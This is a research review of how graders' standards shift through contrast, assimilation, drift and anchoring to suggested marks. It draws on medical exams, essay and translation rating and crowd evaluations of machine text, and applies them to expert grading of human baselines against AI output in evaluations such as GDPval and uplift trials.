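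The estimated effect of nine high scores varied widely among raters, from 4.52 points for the most susceptible to almost nothing for the least. It was smaller for raters who had marked more examinations of this kind, and for those whose scores seldom differed from the other rater's by enough to require a third opinion. Zhao and colleagues also discuss two earlier analyses of real marking that contradict each other. Attali (2011) found assimilation among professional essay raters on a large standardised test, while Ramineni (2008), using a method much like Zhao and colleagues', found contrast in the United States medical licensing examination.

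### Drift over hours and years

Drift has no consistent direction either. Yeates and colleagues describe one practice OSCE in which scores rose by 0.88 percent per station, so scores for a station were 8.8 percent higher at the end than at the start. In another examination, scores fell by about 3.3 percent between the first and last groups. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* reports that two students who failed that examination would probably have passed in the morning. Meadows and Billington describe a study in which 16 markers rated writing for seven days, and ten were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Other studies in their review found that severity hardly changed.

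The largest data set comes from Canvas, software that many universities use to manage courses. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) found that work graded later got lower scores and ruder, more negative comments. Canvas lists students alphabetically unless the instructor changes the setting, and according to The Hechinger Report, students with surnames from U to Z lose about 0.6 points out of 100.

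Over longer periods, marks seem to rise. In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, O'Connor and Cheema found that the judges of a television dance competition gave higher ratings over 20 seasons, and that professors gave higher grades when they taught the same course again. Better dancing or better teaching might explain those increases, so O'Connor and Cheema also had people rate short stories in random order over two weeks. These ratings also rose. They argue that judging becomes easier with practice, and that this ease makes judgments more favourable. A tired instructor can mark more harshly as the evening goes on and still be more generous the next year. If a team grades all its AI output in the first week and all its human work in the second, either kind of drift could change the gap between the two sets of marks, even if seeing the AI output had no effect.

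### Why the results disagree

Yeates and colleagues suggest that marking criteria may have protected the Keele examiners from contrast effects. These examiners rated five aspects of a performance using prompts written for the task. They knew the correct diagnosis, and some months earlier they had practised scoring videos and compared their results. But the British and Albertan examiners also had descriptions of the behaviour to look for, and their scores still showed a contrast effect. Strict guidelines did not help the essay markers studied by Hughes, Keeling and Tuck either. The Keele examiners also varied widely in severity, which would be unexpected if the criteria had given them all the same fixed standard.

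Written criteria may influence a marker's standard less than the examples she has seen. In *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, Davis asked 20 experienced English teachers to score recorded answers from a speaking test before they had any training or had seen the rubric. With only some scored sample answers to guide them, they were already about as consistent as raters in real tests normally are. Training then brought their scores closer to the official ones. Even so, Davis found small but significant correlations between each teacher's successive scores.

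Training and experience may weaken the influence of earlier work, but they don't explain why that influence is sometimes assimilation and sometimes contrast. Zhao and colleagues found less assimilation among experienced raters. In the 2011 experiment, however, more and less experienced physicians gave similar scores, so experience did not visibly reduce contrast.

The mix of quality is a better explanation for the result at Keele. The experiments showed markers a block of only good or only poor work. At Keele, the students before a video were on average 3.1 points better than the performance in the video in one condition and 3.6 points worse in the other, and only 30 percent of the stronger groups reached the level of a good performance. *Relatively speaking* suggests that clinicians average their recent cases, in which case the effects of good and poor candidates in a mixed sequence would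 largely cancel out. But mixed quality can only shrink a contrast effect, so it doesn't explain the assimilation in China.

Workload might explain the assimilation. Each of the 88 raters gave nearly 1,700 scores in five days, or more than 330 a day. Zhao and colleagues think that raters under this pressure work half automatically and lack the energy to compare one essay with another. Attali's finding that the effect was smaller after longer gaps between ratings fits this explanation. The essays were also about the same pictures and hard to tell apart, which favours assimilation in Mussweiler's theory. Yeates and colleagues, however, suggest that a heavier workload makes contrast more likely. A doctor who rates a trainee on a ward also has to diagnose the patient and keep them safe, so they expect more contrast there than in an OSCE. Workload can explain either result after the fact until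 an experiment varies it.

Some of the disagreement may be statistical. In the experiments, researchers chose what the markers saw. Examination records contain only the scores that markers gave, which depend on the marker's severity as well as on the work. If the hydrologist gives every answer one point too many on Monday and one point too few on Tuesday, high scores will tend to follow high scores and low scores will tend to follow low ones. This looks like assimilation even though no answer affected another. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for each rater's average severity, but not for changes in severity during the five days. It is somewhat reassuring that neighbouring errors in their simplest model appeared independent. The Keele study has a similar weakness because it classed the earlier students as stronger or weaker by the scores the examiner had given them. An examiner in a lenient mood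 could give high scores to both those students and the video, which would hide some of the contrast effect.

The British and Albertan analysis has the opposite problem. Yeates, Moreau and Eva measured each score as a distance from the average for its station and circuit, so that harsh examiners and hard stations would not distort the results. But distances from an average must add up to zero. If one candidate is far above the average, the others must average slightly below it, even if the examiner forgets each candidate immediately. For n candidates with random scores, the correlation between any two of these distances is −1/(n − 1). In a circuit of 20, this alone would let the average of three earlier candidates explain about 1 percent of the variation in the next score, rising to nearly 5 percent in a circuit of 10 and nearly 9 percent in a circuit of 8.

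The team tested its method on sets of twenty random numbers, a size at which the problem is small. If the real circuits were much shorter, part of the 11 percent would be an artefact. But that would not explain why candidates four to six places back mattered most, because the arithmetic links every pair of candidates equally.

Live evidence from speed dating avoids some of these problems. Bhargava and Fisman looked at how attractive the previous partner was, instead of whether the dater had said yes to that partner. People were less likely to say yes after meeting someone attractive. Only recent partners mattered, and the effect weakened somewhat with experience. The effect came almost entirely from men, and choosing a date is very different from marking an essay. Still, the study shows that contrast can occur outside the laboratory when the sequence mixes people of all kinds. The experiments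 should count for more than the examination records in judging whether strong work can lower the next score, but the records are a better guide to how often this happens when nobody has arranged the order.

### From trainees and essays to AI output

Reading several AI answers and then a human one resembles the experiments more than a live examination, because the AI answers come in a block and, if the model is good, are all strong. The expert also works slowly, as those in *GDPval* did, while the Chinese raters graded more than forty essays an hour over an eight-hour day. If workload causes assimilation, expert graders should be less prone to it. The medical results therefore suggest that the human answer's score is more likely to be lowered than raised, if the expert thinks the AI answers are better. They also suggest that professional experience, a warning or a detailed rubric would not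 reliably prevent the lowering.

That proviso matters because none of these experiments tested the effect of length. They compared good trainees with borderline ones and good essays with worse ones. An AI answer can be three times as long as a human one without being any better. If the hydrologist finds the model's three pages vague and padded, a contrast effect would raise her colleague's mark.

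Examiners in these experiments were also comparing similar people. Every trainee in the videos was at the same stage, and examiners use the Mini-CEX scale to rate each one against expectations, which invites comparison with other trainees. Graders may not treat a machine as part of the same group, which could make the contrast much weaker, as with the extremely attractive faces in Cogan and colleagues' study.

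The essay experiments may also be a poor guide to which human work would suffer most. Grades for average essays shifted more than grades for good ones, but the good essays were still among the best in the pile. If graders saw answers from a model that outperforms nearly every specialist, even the best human answers would no longer rank at the top, and under Parducci's formula their grades would fall the most. Ordinary examinations can't test this because they seldom include a candidate who is far better than everyone else.

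The consequences would also depend on how researchers report the human baseline. In the 2011 experiment, a difference of 0.67 points, about 13 percent of the scale, came with a rise in failing scores from 24 to 55 percent, because all the videos were borderline. If a study of AI reports the share of human answers that experts consider acceptable, and many of those answers are borderline, a similar shift in the experts' standards could halve the apparent success rate of human professionals while lowering their average score only slightly.

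## Experiments on raters of machine-written text and on raters shown a suggested mark

The doctors and teachers in those experiments compared people with other people. Researchers who evaluate language models have also varied what raters see beside or before a machine-written text, and some have shown raters a suggested mark. Much of this work dates from 2020 to 2024. The clearest experiment used a model that wrote worse than people, so it tests the reverse of the hydrologist's case, which is whether seeing good human work lowers the marks raters give machine text.

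### Machine stories alone and beside human ones

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rate very short stories. People had written some of the stories for a Reddit forum that sets story prompts, and GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, wrote the others for the same 200 prompts. The researchers cut every story to 150 words or fewer, so length can't explain what they found. Some workers rated only human stories or only machine stories, one at a time. Others scored a human story and a machine story for the same prompt side by side.

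| Quality, rated from 1 to 5 | Machine story alone | Machine story beside a human one | Human story alone (three runs) | Human story beside a machine one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.44 | 2.70 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.49 |
| Coherence | 3.82 | 3.39 | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.83 |
| Likability | 3.42 | 2.99 | 3.37 to 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Grammar | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.86 to 4.00 | 3.83 |

Workers who saw only machine stories gave them nearly the same marks as other workers gave human stories. When workers saw a machine story beside a human one, the machine story's marks fell by 0.74 points for relevance and by 0.43 for both coherence and likability. The comparison did not raise the human stories' marks, and those for coherence and grammar were slightly lower than in all three earlier runs.

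Each version of the task had different workers, so some of these changes may be chance. The marks for the same human stories varied from one day to another by 0.25 points for relevance and 0.36 for likability. The machine stories' marks fell by about three times that much for relevance, but by barely more than that for likability. Many workers also rushed, and on average about 42 percent of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a task. A second story on the screen may have helped hurried readers notice what was wrong with the first. If so, they were reading better but applying the same standard. Karpinska and colleagues see the lower marks as an improvement and recommend showing human text alongside machine text.

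The results only partly fit the theories of comparison. Under Parducci's formula, being shown beside a weak story should also have raised the human stories' marks. Wedell and colleagues found that faces shown in pairs were rated more alike, but the paired stories' marks moved apart. Perhaps workers give anything that seems acceptable a mark between 3.5 and 4, then take points off the worse of two texts. If experts do the same, a human answer shown beside a better answer from one of today's much stronger models would lose marks, while the AI answer would gain none.

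Three English teachers rated the same stories one at a time, starting with all the human ones and rating the machine ones a week later. They did not know that a machine had written the second batch. On average, they gave the human stories 4.38 for coherence and 3.82 for relevance, and the machine stories 3.73 and 2.54. Three more teachers, hired through a freelance site, also preferred the human stories. All six read the human stories first, so the machine text cannot have influenced the human marks, but some of the gap may be a contrast effect on the machine stories. A group that read the machine stories first would have shown how much, and would also have tested whether seeing machine text changes the marks people give human work.

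In interviews, the first three teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle their rating scale, and had to reset it for the machine stories because those were so much worse. An expert who spends more than an hour on each comparison, as those in *GDPval* did, may finish the job before doing that many.

### When bad sentences lower the marks of good ones

Translation raters show the opposite pattern. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly comparison of translation systems in which raters score sentences from 0 to 100, usually within a longer document. To check that raters are paying attention, the organisers repeat some documents after spoiling several sentences with stray words from other texts. A rater therefore scores the unchanged sentences twice, once in the original document and once among spoiled sentences. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context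 in human evaluation of machine translation*, used these repeats as a natural experiment.

In the 2022 data, untouched sentences before the first spoiled one scored almost the same as in the original document, with an average difference of 0.26 points across 2,378 pairs. Untouched sentences after a spoiled one scored an average of 1.9 points lower than in the original, across 8,924 pairs. The most common difference was still zero, so the average reflects larger drops in a minority of cases. Knowles and Lo found a similar effect in data from 2019 and 2020, but not in 2021 or among the English–Japanese raters in 2022.

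This is assimilation, since a contrast effect would have made a sound sentence look better after a garbled one. The result may differ from that of the story experiment because the sentences all belong to one document by one system. In Schwarz and Bless's terms, the rater includes the spoiled sentence in their picture of the translation instead of using it as a standard for comparison. Knowles and Lo suggest that such glaring errors may worsen the rater's view of the whole system. They also point out that the errors make the document inconsistent, so a sound sentence may actually fit it less well.

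Separate answers by the hydrologist's colleague and by a model are more like the two stories. But a participant in an uplift trial may paste a chatbot's paragraph into their own answer. If the hydrologist finds a serious mistake in that paragraph, she may trust the participant's own paragraphs less.

Knowles and Lo also found a statistical problem that can look like a shift in standard. Raters use the scale in very different ways. When a group of them scored the same hundred or so sentences, one never went below 52, and another gave every sentence a mark between 83 and 87. To make such raters comparable, the organisers standardise each score:

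z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the score, μ is the average of the rater's scores and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. The organisers have sometimes calculated μ and σ separately for each batch of work. Suppose the hydrologist gives the half page an 8 in two different batches. Its standardised score is +1 in a batch of human answers with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, but −1 in a batch of mostly AI answers with an average of 9 and a standard deviation of 1. Seeing the AI answers now seems to have lowered her opinion of the half page, although she gave it the same mark both times. Knowles and Lo recommend calculating μ and σ from a common set of sentences that every rater has scored, which removes this artefact.

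Translation researchers have since turned to more detailed methods. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes the current state of the art, in which expert raters mark each error in a translation and record its type and severity. Raters' overall impressions can affect which errors they see, so an error count can be influenced, as a position on a slider can.

### Checklists and the order of the work

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to check news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. Four language models had written most of the texts, and the rest were reference texts that came with the datasets. Workers saw the texts in pairs. In some pairs, the researchers swapped in a text that answered a different request, to check whether workers were paying attention. Workers rightly called these texts irrelevant,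 but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither kind of error depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form an opinion of the whole text, which then influences their judgement of the details.

The checklist may also have affected the overall marks. One group of workers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Another group looked for the listed errors first and then gave an overall mark. For almost every kind of error, the second group's marks were more closely related to the errors found. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the list had primed these workers.

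The closer agreement could also arise because the second group supplied both the errors and the marks, while the first group's marks were compared with errors reported by other people. If a worker wrongly thinks a text contradicts itself, that mistake affects both their error report and their overall mark, so the two will agree better even if the list has primed nobody. A third group could have identified the errors for comparison with both sets of marks.

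The second group's marks were only slightly lower overall, but the order of the five sources changed:

| Source | Mark without a checklist | Mark after the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Reference texts | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

Hosking and colleagues report that the reference texts got the lowest marks of the five, but this is true only among workers who had used the checklist, and by just 0.01 points. Among the other workers, the reference texts came third. This is weak evidence that people already preferred machine text in 2023. It is even weaker evidence that reading machine text lowered the references' marks, because every reference text appeared beside a model's text and none was marked alone. The workers' own error reports don't establish which texts were better, because the workers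 missed many factual errors, especially in texts with an assertive tone.

The order of two questions can change what raters report. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people were asked whether tweets were hateful and whether they were offensive. They called 46.6 percent of the tweets hateful when asked about hatefulness first, but 39.3 percent when asked about offensive language first.

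A tweet's position in the batch also matters, though less. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels from 908 Americans who each labelled a randomly ordered batch of 50 tweets. People were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom is the most likely cause. They could not test for contrast or assimilation, because everyone who got the same batch read it in the same order, so a given tweet always followed the same one. This is another example of drift, here within a single short task.

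### Raters who see a suggested mark

Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested whether a number on the screen changes how people rate chatbot replies. They randomly assigned 77 crowd workers to four versions of a task in which workers rated replies from three small models for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. In two versions, workers also saw the reply a person had given in the conversation, labelled with a value of 100 for each quality. The other two versions showed neither the human reply nor the number.

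When workers rated both qualities on one screen, the average rating was 72.94 with the human reply and its value of 100 shown, and 58.92 without them. When they rated one quality at a time, the averages were 69.02 with them and 61.25 without. Showing the human reply therefore moved the ratings towards 100, whereas it should have made the machine replies look worse if contrast had been the stronger effect.

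Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the number or the human reply caused the difference. On a free scale, a worker who sees 100 also learns what size of number to use, whereas one who sees nothing might mark a good reply as 10 or as 80. Some of the gap may therefore reflect different units rather than different opinions of the replies.

Workers who rated both qualities on one screen also agreed more when they saw the human reply and its value. Their agreement on readability rose from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. Santhanam and colleagues warn that this increase, which researchers would usually welcome, may come from anchoring.

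In a trial published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave teachers suggested marks that were deliberately wrong. The training module *The harsh verdict gets a pass* describes the trial. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and 1,339 practising Greek teachers took part. Some marked a piece of work that deserved 8 out of 10 and others marked one that deserved 2, but the suggested mark was always 5. Half the teachers read that the suggestion came from a colleague, and half that it came from an algorithm.

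When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' marks were 22 percent further from the correct mark if they thought the suggestion came from an algorithm rather than a colleague. When the suggestion was too generous, its supposed source made no measurable difference. Every teacher in this comparison saw a suggestion, so it doesn't show how much the harsh suggestions themselves lowered marks.

The teachers deferred to the algorithm even though they rated its ability below a colleague's, whether the suggestion was harsh or generous. On average, they were also unwilling to let AI grade work and doubted that it was ethical. But they saw harshness as less of a sign of low ability in the algorithm than in a colleague, which partly made up for the lower rating. General distrust of AI may therefore offer little protection against deferring to it. The module also cites a trial in which a short course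 on AI did not significantly reduce students' reliance on wrong advice but led them to reject correct advice more often.

This matters for human baselines because AI suggestions could lower human scores even without contrast effects. Suppose an automated grader gives long answers higher marks and suggests 5 for the half page. The hydrologist, who would have given it an 8, may settle on 7 without having read any AI answers. The teacher trial suggests that people are less likely to correct harsh mistakes like this when they come from a machine. The software engineers who checked model graders in *sudo L7* were in a similar position, although they judged programs, not essays.

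### Why a number attracts and an example can repel

A suggested mark is a possible answer to the question the grader is trying to answer. When the hydrologist sees a 5, she asks herself whether the half page could be worth 5, and in Mussweiler's theory she then looks for facts that fit. The missing monitoring timetable comes to mind more easily than the sound advice about pumping. The suggestion may also be useful evidence, since whoever made it has presumably read the answer. A simple way to describe the result is a weighted average:

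m = (1 − k)x + ks

Here x is the mark the rater would have given unaided, s is the suggestion, and k is the weight she gives it, between 0 and 1. If x is 8 and k is 0.25, a suggested 5 lowers her mark to 7.25 and a suggested 10 raises it to 8.5.

A model's answer of quality 10 gives the grader another text to compare the half page with. It also extends the range of quality she has seen, which lowers the half page's mark under Parducci's formula. The answer doesn't suggest a mark for the half page and reveals little about whether the half page is right. Seeing it can therefore lower the mark, even though seeing a suggested mark of 10 can raise it.

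The translation data suggest that the important difference is what the rater thinks she can learn from the earlier item. A garbled sentence is a separate text from the next one, but the same system produced both, so the rater has reason to expect more errors. She has no such reason when one specialist's poor answer is followed by another specialist's answer. This explanation is tentative because none of these studies varied whether raters believed that the texts had a common source.

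In practice, graders often see numbers and examples together. After marking four AI answers, the hydrologist has four strong texts in mind and four 9s she has just written down. The texts may lower her next mark while the 9s raise it. That would fit Huang and colleagues' finding of both effects in the same ratings, and it may be one reason the examination records conflict.

Santhanam and colleagues planned to test the number and the example separately. The same could be done for AI output with four groups of graders. One group would read a strong AI answer, one would see only its mark, one would see both, and one would see neither. All four would then mark the same half page. If this explanation is right, the group that saw only the answer should give the lowest marks, and the group that saw only its mark should give the highest.

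## Studies in which experts grade both AI and human work

No such four-group experiment has been found, nor has any other randomised test of how seeing AI output first affects the grading of human work. Researchers have run many studies in which experts grade human and AI work on the same tasks to find out which is better. The graders read a lot of AI output, so a contrast effect could have lowered the human marks in many of these studies. Whether it did depends on what the graders had read before each piece of human work, which few researchers have examined.

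### The closest evidence

Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) suspected that reading AI and human answers together had distorted the results of their study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*. They asked 45 people in Japan, 30 of them doctors or nurses, to rate written explanations for intensive-care patients near death and their families. Each of the 15 questions had three answers. An intensive-care specialist wrote one, ChatGPT (running GPT-5) wrote another, and a different specialist revised a ChatGPT draft to make the third. Raters saw the three answers together, in random order and without labels.

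The doctors and nurses gave the specialists' answers a median score of 3.7 out of 5 for medical validity, compared with 3.5 for ChatGPT's answers and 4.0 for the revised drafts. For empathy, the medians were 3.2, 3.2 and 4.3. Kokita and colleagues warn that showing the answers together may have "promoted comparative rather than independent judgments" and made the differences look larger, but they did not measure this. They could have had a separate group rate the specialists' answers alone. A median empathy score well above 3.2 from that group would have suggested that seeing the other answers lowered the specialists' scores.

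The hydrologist read long answers that came straight from a model, but in this study ChatGPT's own answers were the shortest, with a median of 234 Japanese characters compared with 336 for the specialists' answers. They also scored no better than the specialists' answers overall. Only the revised drafts, which a person and a model had produced together, were clearly stronger than the specialists' work. If contrast lowered the specialists' marks, those drafts were the likely cause.

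*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), a study at a hospital in southern Israel, came closer to the order in question, although it had a different purpose. Each of five physicians with no formal training in using LLMs put five difficult cases from their own practice to three models and rated the 15 final answers. They then submitted five new cases and received four unlabelled answers to each, three from the models and one from a human researcher who had searched the medical literature by hand. Every physician had therefore read at least 15 AI answers before seeing a human one.

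The human answers had an overall median of 4 out of 5, the same as the AI answers, and the physicians rated them higher for reliability, new information and clarity. The evidence for those three advantages is weak, because the team tested eight qualities and none of the three p-values (0.042, 0.034 and 0.010) would remain significant after the usual correction for eight tests. All the scores also came from the same five people. If the earlier AI answers did lower the marks for the human answers, they did not lower them enough to put them below the AI answers.

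Because every physician went through the first round, the study cannot show whether the human answers would have scored even higher without it. But the physicians also rated how well each answer met their expectations, which is close to a measure of their standard. If the first round had raised those expectations, the AI answers should have scored lower on this question in the second. Their median fell from 3.5 to 3, but the two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p > 0.9). The comparison is loose, because in the first round the physicians themselves questioned the models and knew they were rating AI answers.

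The team also gave all the answers in the second round a similar length, layout and style. This removed the most obvious differences between the half page and the three-page answers. In Mussweiler's theory, such similarity also makes assimilation more likely. The study therefore suggests that AI answers of ordinary quality do little to lower the marks of human answers in the same format, but it is weaker evidence about long and elaborate AI answers.

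A German survey used the opposite order. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026) showed 224 people two replies to a question from an online health forum. The first was about 55 words from a physiotherapist, and the second was about 290 words from ChatGPT (running GPT-4), with numbered sections and bullet points. Participants rated the physiotherapist's reply 2.6 out of 5 for empathy and 3.1 for comprehensibility, and ChatGPT's 4.4 for both. They also rated the length of ChatGPT's reply as more appropriate (4 versus 2).

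Anyone who rated the physiotherapist's reply before reading ChatGPT's cannot have marked it down because of ChatGPT's. A short human answer can therefore score far below a long AI answer even when it comes first, so a low mark for human work graded after AI output is not, by itself, evidence of contrast. The order may instead have helped ChatGPT, since a thorough reply can look better after a brief one. But the survey used only one question, and the participants may have judged the replies against chatbot answers they had read at home.

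### What shuffling does and does not prevent

*AI, write an essay for me* (2023) reported that teachers rated ChatGPT's argumentative essays higher than human-written ones. The AI essays may simply have been better. Researchers usually shuffle AI and human work so that neither always comes first, but how well this controls for contrast effects depends on how the work is presented to graders.

When human and AI answers are shuffled into one long pile, both kinds follow strong answers about equally often. If reading a strong answer lowers the next mark, it lowers marks for both kinds, and the difference between their averages changes little. Both averages can still fall, so the human answers may score lower than they would have in a pile of only human work.

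Shuffling helps less when graders see all the answers to one question as a set, because they always see the human and AI answers side by side. If the AI answer is better, contrast can lower the human mark and raise the AI mark, whichever comes first on the page.

*MedBot vs RealDoc* (Weber, Noll and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' and AI replies to 103 questions from an online forum on rare lung diseases. The physicians had posted their replies on the forum. GPT-4 and BioMistral 7B, a much smaller medical model, each generated a reply to every question. Four other physicians, who did not know that AI was involved, rated all 309 replies from 1 to 5 on correctness, comprehensibility, relevance and empathy. The survey software shuffled the replies and prevented the raters from directly comparing answers to the same question.

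GPT-4's replies averaged 4.1, the forum physicians' 3.6 and BioMistral's 3.3. Contrast between neighbouring replies is unlikely to have created the gap between GPT-4 and the physicians, because each kind of reply had a similar mix of neighbours. The physicians' average is harder to interpret, because GPT-4's replies may have lowered it and BioMistral's weaker replies may have raised it. A hospital that wanted to know whether its own physicians reached 4, which meant "mostly correct" on the correctness scale, would do better to have their replies rated without any AI replies alongside them.

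Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, showed raters the AI and human answers to each question together. They drew 50 questions at random from those that had come up in the daily work of radiation oncologists at European hospitals. Three senior specialists and an open medical model based on Meta's Llama 3 answered each one. The physician who had asked the question and a second physician then rated the four shuffled answers from 1 to 5. The physicians who had asked the questions gave the specialists an average of 3.63 and the model 3.38, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

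The specialists' answers were also much shorter, with a median of about 17 words compared with 36 for the model's. Appearing next to an answer twice as long therefore didn't make the human answers score lower than the model's. This is only mild evidence against a contrast effect from AI output, because the model's answers were no better than the specialists' and the researchers had told the model to be very brief. Three of the four answers in each set were also human, so if the raters based their standard on the average of what they read, as clinicians seem to do with trainees, that standard came mostly from other specialists.

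### A test that the existing data may allow

Three of these medical teams put the answers in random order, but none included order in its planned statistical analysis. They could have, because random order creates a small experiment within each study. In the study of rare lung diseases, for example, some physicians' replies happened to come straight after GPT-4's and others straight after BioMistral's. If contrast affected the raters, the physicians' replies should have scored lower after GPT-4's than after BioMistral's.

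| Study | Scores given to human-only work | Comparison that could show contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Rare lung diseases | 412 for correctness | Replies just after GPT-4 against replies just after BioMistral |
| Intensive care | 450 for medical validity | Specialists' answers at the top of a set against those below a revised draft |
| Radiation oncology | 300 for quality | Specialists' answers above the model's against those below it |

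The lung disease study is the most promising of the three because GPT-4's replies were clearly better than the physicians' and BioMistral's were clearly worse. About 137 of the 412 correctness scores would have followed a GPT-4 reply, and about as many would have followed a BioMistral reply. If we treat the scores as independent, this comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about a third of a point. The contrast effect in the experiments with doctors was typically 0.6 standard deviations, which would be nearly 0.6 points here. A single reply in a mixed pile probably has less influence than a block of strong performances, so finding no difference would not rule out a smaller effect.

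The other two comparisons are harder to interpret, because a rater who sees a whole set can read ahead or go back. The model in the radiation oncology study was also no better than the specialists, so contrast theories would predict little effect. But Dennstädt and colleagues have published all the ratings, so anyone could run the comparison if there is still a record of the order of the answers.

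In the intensive-care study, comparing early marks with late ones would not show whether reading AI output changed how raters graded human work. By the last question, each rater had read 42 answers, 28 of them from ChatGPT or based on its drafts. But all the raters went through the questions in the same order, so a fall in the marks for the specialists' answers could simply mean that the later questions were harder to answer well.

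### Choosing between deliverables

OpenAI used pairwise comparisons in *GDPval*, so the results would have changed little if its experts had become stricter overall. For the main results, from 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues ran seven models three times on each of 220 tasks and had three experts compare each result with a professional's deliverable. The experts judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons.

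A change in the experts' priorities could have changed this percentage. Suppose an expert has ranked a dozen pieces of AI work and now expects every report to open with a summary and a chart. She may then pick an AI report over a sound human one without a chart, although she would have chosen the human report a week earlier. The change in her priorities would look like an improvement in AI performance.

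Two experts who judged the same work agreed 71 percent of the time. Two people choosing between two deliverables by coin toss would agree half the time, so the experts' individual choices varied a good deal. The agreement rate cannot show whether all the experts' priorities changed in the same way.

The experts' written reasons would be more informative. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped them by why the models lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed the instructions, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Researchers could use the same method to see whether an expert's reasons changed between the first few comparisons and later ones. If experts increasingly complained that the human deliverable was thin or plain, their priorities had probably changed. The main analysis does not break the results down by how much AI work an expert had already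 seen.

Each task had only one human deliverable, which was used in 63 comparisons, nine for each of the seven models. An expert who judged several comparisons for the same task could have come to recognise that deliverable, and might have guessed that a person had made it.

These seven models are now well behind the best ones. If experts repeated the exercise with current models, they would see more AI work that was better than the professional's, so contrast would have more chance to affect how they grade the human work. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that increasingly strong models could eventually replace the human baseline. Experts would then no longer be grading human work, so the problem of unfair marks for human work would not arise.

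In *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), investment bankers rated AI-made deliverables, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, by how close each was to something they would send to a senior colleague, without comparing it to a rival deliverable. None received the top rating, "sendable as-is". Tying the scale to a standard from the bankers' own jobs may make it steadier. It may still shift somewhat, because the consultants who watched trainee doctors changed even their estimates of how typical trainees would do.

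The study also has no human figure to compare with the zero. Human bankers had completed each of the tasks, in about five hours on average. If other bankers rated that work on the same scale and found only a few of the deliverables ready to send without changes, the models would look less far behind. For a fair comparison, the bankers rating the human work should not have just spent a day reading AI deliverables.

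### When the same graders score both groups in a trial

In an uplift trial, humans produce all the work that graders read, but half of them may have had a chatbot's help. Some trials avoid contrast effects in grading by using questions with fixed answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In five of its eight sets of questions, participants picked from a list of options. Contrast cannot have affected those five results, because scoring with an answer key doesn't get stricter after a run of good answers. However, this method doesn't work for open-ended plans or explanations.

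*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) compared health workers' answers with and without ChatGPT-3.5. In March 2024, 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Lagos answered 15 common questions about women's health using their usual resources, then answered all of them again with ChatGPT. A panel of four clinicians scored the 1,080 answers in random order without knowing which had involved ChatGPT. The ChatGPT-aided answers scored higher on all six measures, with the largest gains in completeness, empathy and overall preference.

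Most of the health workers had typed the question into ChatGPT word for word, so many of the 36 aided answers to each question were probably based on similar model text. A clinician who has read a dozen such answers knows what the model usually includes and may notice when an unaided answer leaves it out, which could have widened the gap in completeness scores. But the aided answers may well have been more complete, and the two explanations can't be separated using the panel's scores.

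A second panel, of eight women who used the health service behind the study, compared pairs of aided and unaided answers and chose the more caring, the more trustworthy and the easier to understand. Like the clinicians, they favoured the aided answers. Greater strictness alone cannot produce a preference within a pair, so this supports the clinicians' finding that the aided answers were better, but not the size of the difference they found. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because every health worker wrote the aided answers after the unaided ones.

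*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* divided its essays into batches for grading. If the batches were small and mixed the trial's groups at random, some essays by people without AI access would have been graded alongside many by people with it, and others alongside few. Comparing the marks of these two sets of essays would show whether the other essays in a batch affected an essay's mark.

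Interviews with practitioners suggest that shifts in graders' standards have received little attention. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine methodological challenges from interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and such shifts are not among them. The paper mentions blinding the people who assess the results, but as a partial remedy for participants' expectations of what AI can do.

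Interference, one of the nine challenges, describes the underlying problem. A trial assumes that one participant's result does not depend on which group the other participants are in. The practitioners worried about people who pass on what they learned from a chatbot, and about people in the unaided group who secretly use one. Graders who read both groups' work can create the same kind of dependence after the participants have finished. If the aided answers raise the graders' standard, an unaided participant's score depends on how much AI helped the aided participants.

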